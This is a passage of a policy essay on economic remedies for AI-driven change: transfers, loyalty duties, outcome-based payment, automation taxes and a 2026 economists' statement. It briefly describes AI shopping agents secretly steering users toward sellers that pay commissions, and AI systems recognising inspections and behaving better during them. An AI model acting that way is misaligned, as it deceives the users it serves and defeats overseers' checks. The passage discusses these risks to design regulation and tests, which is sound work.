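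The government could buy such firms itself. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel, though citizens get no dividend from it. But a government that depended on AI companies' profits would have less reason to tax them, break up monopolies or stop them from selling anything harmful.

### What payments leave out

A government income gives people influence as customers, but it doesn't make anyone need their work. Where machines do most of the work, a strike does little damage, with or without that income. The income would help a machinist who wanted to resign because her factory used leaky leather, since she could still pay her rent. But if a machine could replace her immediately, the factory would go on using the leather.

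Governments can also cut or stop transfers. Alaska's governor halved the dividend even though the people who lost it could vote him out. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes might find it even easier to cut payments, at a time when people would depend on them most.

And it does nothing for the man who has enough money but whose AI agent buys him boots that leak.

### Agents with a duty of loyalty

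Estate agents and solicitors generally have a legal duty to put their clients' interests first, and they can't take secret commissions. Lawmakers could impose a similar duty of loyalty on companies that supply AI agents. A supplier would have to disclose who else was paying it, and could not steer a user towards a shop because the shop paid more.

Some evidence from financial advice suggests that such duties work. Courts in some American states hold certain advisers to a duty of loyalty that other advisers don't have. Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi found that this duty raised customers' risk-adjusted returns on retirement products by about a quarter of a percentage point a year.

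American regulators have come close to applying this to software. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed requiring brokers and advisers to remove or neutralise conflicts of interest in the algorithms that guide investors, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The Data Care Act would impose a duty of loyalty on online services, but it has not passed since senators first introduced it in 2018.

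Lina Khan and David Pozen argued in 2019 that a duty of this kind would conflict with the duty company directors already owe their shareholders. In their view, a firm that makes its money by influencing users can't serve both users and shareholders faithfully, and they would rather change the business model by law. If agents couldn't be funded by commissions, users would have to pay for them, and the man with £20 might end up with a worse agent.

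A regulator could test for disloyalty by running a mock shop like the one Allouah and colleagues built, randomly varying which sellers pay commission, and checking whether the agent's purchases change. This would catch steering, but a loyal agent can still know too little about its principal. Loyalty also wouldn't keep agents' mistakes independent of each other, which Hadfield and Koh gave as a condition for prices to keep reflecting what people want.

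### Paying suppliers by how customers fare

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI-run intermediary that would bargain for thousands of people at once and pay suppliers according to how much those people benefited, judged by their own values. A gym, for example, would earn more if its members stayed healthy, whether or not they renewed their memberships.

For example, when boots sold for £70, the maker earned £10 on a sound pair and £40 on a leaky one. Suppose the intermediary holds back part of the price until spring and pays it only if the boots have kept their owner's feet dry. If it holds back more than £30, the maker earns less on a leaky pair than on a sound one. A buyer with thousands of members might be able to insist on those terms, though no single customer could.

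One aim of *Full-Stack Alignment* is to pay companies that make AI assistants when their users' lives go well, which requires a measure of a good life that the companies can't game. The American government ran into a simpler version of this problem in the 1980s and 1990s, when it rewarded job-training agencies whose trainees found work. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke found that agencies adjusted the dates on which trainees officially finished to improve their figures. James Heckman, Carolyn Heinrich and Jeffrey Smith compared the official measures with a randomised experiment and found that the measures hardly predicted how much the training helped people in the long run.

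Edelman and colleagues want to measure values instead of raw preferences. In their method, a language model asks people what they focus on when making a difficult choice, to find the concerns behind their slogans. In one test, 89% of a representative sample of Americans thought the process and its result were fair. This is an encouraging sign that people would accept the method, but no supplier in the test stood to earn money by influencing the answers.

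The timing of the intermediary's measurements also matters. *A model of behavioral manipulation* (2023) studies platforms that know which products are "glossy", meaning they seem better at first than they are. The platform's extra knowledge helps users if the gloss wears off quickly. If the gloss lasts, the platform steers users to glossy products and leaves them worse off, and a wider choice of products increases the harm. An intermediary that surveyed its members after a month would therefore reward gloss. One that waited three years would reward quality, but small suppliers would go out of business before they were paid.

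If the intermediary randomly assigned boots to members, a maker could not improve its score by selling only to people who walk in dry weather. But some members would have to spend a winter in the worse boots, and many would object to random assignment for anything more important, such as a therapist.

All of this still relies on a proxy for what people want. But the intermediary could revise its measure when members complained, whereas a company selling a habit-forming app would not want to. The intermediary would also need oversight, because whoever decided what counted as benefit for thousands of people would have considerable power over what got made.

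### Inspecting machines and taxing those that serve nobody

Keeping production aimed at people in the first place is harder, because sales figures don't show when it has stopped serving them. Ely and Szentes conclude that transparency is crucial. An inspector could provide some transparency by using the test budgets suggested earlier to check whether a purchasing system buys too much AI.

Small biases would take many tests to detect. If each test has a typical error of 5%, an inspector needs about 100 tests to detect a bias of 1% with reasonable confidence, and about 10,000 to detect one of 0.1%. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave better during it. So inspection would mainly delay the divergence between production and what people want, though possibly for a long time.

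Governments have begun to require some access to AI systems, but not to find out whether those systems lean towards buying more machines. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

Edelman and colleagues also suggest a higher tax on activity detached from people, such as financial speculation in which one trader's gain is another's loss. Ordinary value-added tax does the opposite. Firms pay tax on their sales and get back the tax on their purchases, so only the final customer bears it. A group of machine companies that sold only to each other would pay no net tax, however big it grew.

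But a company that makes lathes for building sewing machines is also two steps from the people who wear the boots sewn on them. A tax office would have to judge which chains of purchases will eventually reach a person, and investors in Britain's railways misjudged this even with their own money at stake. Companies could also sell a few consumer goods to qualify for the lower tax rate.

A cruder tax on every new machine would need no such judgement. In Ely and Szentes's example, when all versions sell for £1, a machine that makes 1.1 copies and 90p of consumer goods earns as much as an ordinary one. A tax of 10p per new machine would make it earn a penny less than the ordinary one, so a profit-seeking owner would unplug it. But the owner would need to be able to tell the two apart, and the tax would also fall on useful machines.

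### A tax on automation

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose taxing automation itself to address the layoff trap. They compare remedies by whether each one changes what a firm gains from automating one more task.

Take the earlier industry of ten firms, in which AI saves £14 an hour per task before integration costs, each layoff costs the industry £5 in sales, and the hardest task costs £20 to integrate. Their formulas give these results:

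| Remedy | Tasks firms automate | Tasks that would maximise joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 45% |
| Equal cash payments to everyone | 67.5% | 45% |
| Tax on profits | 67.5% | 45% |
| Workers receive all profits | 65.5% | 45% |
| Five firms agree to hold back | 57.5% (those five) | 45% |
| Laid-off workers recover 80% of their pay, not 50% | 69% | 60% |
| Tax of £4.50 on each automated hour | 45% | 45% |

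Cash payments don't affect how much a firm automates, because they raise its sales by the same amount whatever it does. A tax on profits doesn't either, because the level of automation that gives a firm the most profit before tax also gives it the most after. The automation tax works because it charges each firm for the £4.50 of lost sales it imposes on the other nine. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas still think cash payments can help protect living standards. They would spend the automation tax on retraining, which would shrink the problem and eventually the tax.

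The right tax rate depends on what happens to the people who lose their jobs. If they all soon found equally well-paid work, the industry would lose no sales, and firms should automate 70% of tasks. Keeping the £4.50 tax would limit them to 47.5% and waste much of what AI could save. If laid-off workers moved into better-paid work, the best policy in the model would be a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that the tax needn't be exact, because the loss grows with the square of the error, so a tax half the right size would remove three quarters of the loss from having no tax.

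Korinek and Lockwood start from the need for revenue and give nearly the opposite advice. While people are still the main consumers, they would tax the AI services that households buy and mostly exempt those that firms use, because taxing a firm's tools makes everything it produces more expensive. They accept that a tax on robots could steer inventors towards tools that help workers, but only while workers' skills are worth something. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning found in 2023 that even where inequality justifies taxing robots, the best rate may fall as automation spreads.

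These taxes have different goals. If firms stop doing what a tax targets, the tax has succeeded if it was meant to slow layoffs but failed if it was meant to raise money.

Someone also has to measure automation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* considers a charge on companies' use of AI, and notes that some companies might build their own models if the charge covered only those accessed through an outside supplier. Most would find that too expensive, but the largest could do it. They could also move the work abroad, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest cooperation between countries or a charge at the border.

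No country seems to have tried a tax like theirs. South Korea's 2017 measure, which newspapers called the first robot tax, only reduced a tax break for companies that invested in automation. The European Parliament rejected calls for a robot tax the same year.

### The July 2026 statement

In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the statement. The signatories say that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. According to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), they want leaders to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people.

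The statement is four sentences long and mentions no tax, payment or law, which probably helped it attract so many signatures. The signatories include the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic (Lichtenberg, 2026). The statement is good evidence that leading economists take the problem seriously, but not that they agree on any of the remedies above.

Korinek, who was on leave at Anthropic at the time, argued that waiting for certainty would mean acting too late. Governments have often acted late. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, describes the welfare state, modern income tax and value-added tax as responses to major economic shifts, some of them belated. Alaskans acted sooner, voting for their fund in 1976, a year before oil began to flow through the state's main pipeline. But by then the legislature had already spent most of the $900 million that oil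 companies paid for drilling rights in 1969.
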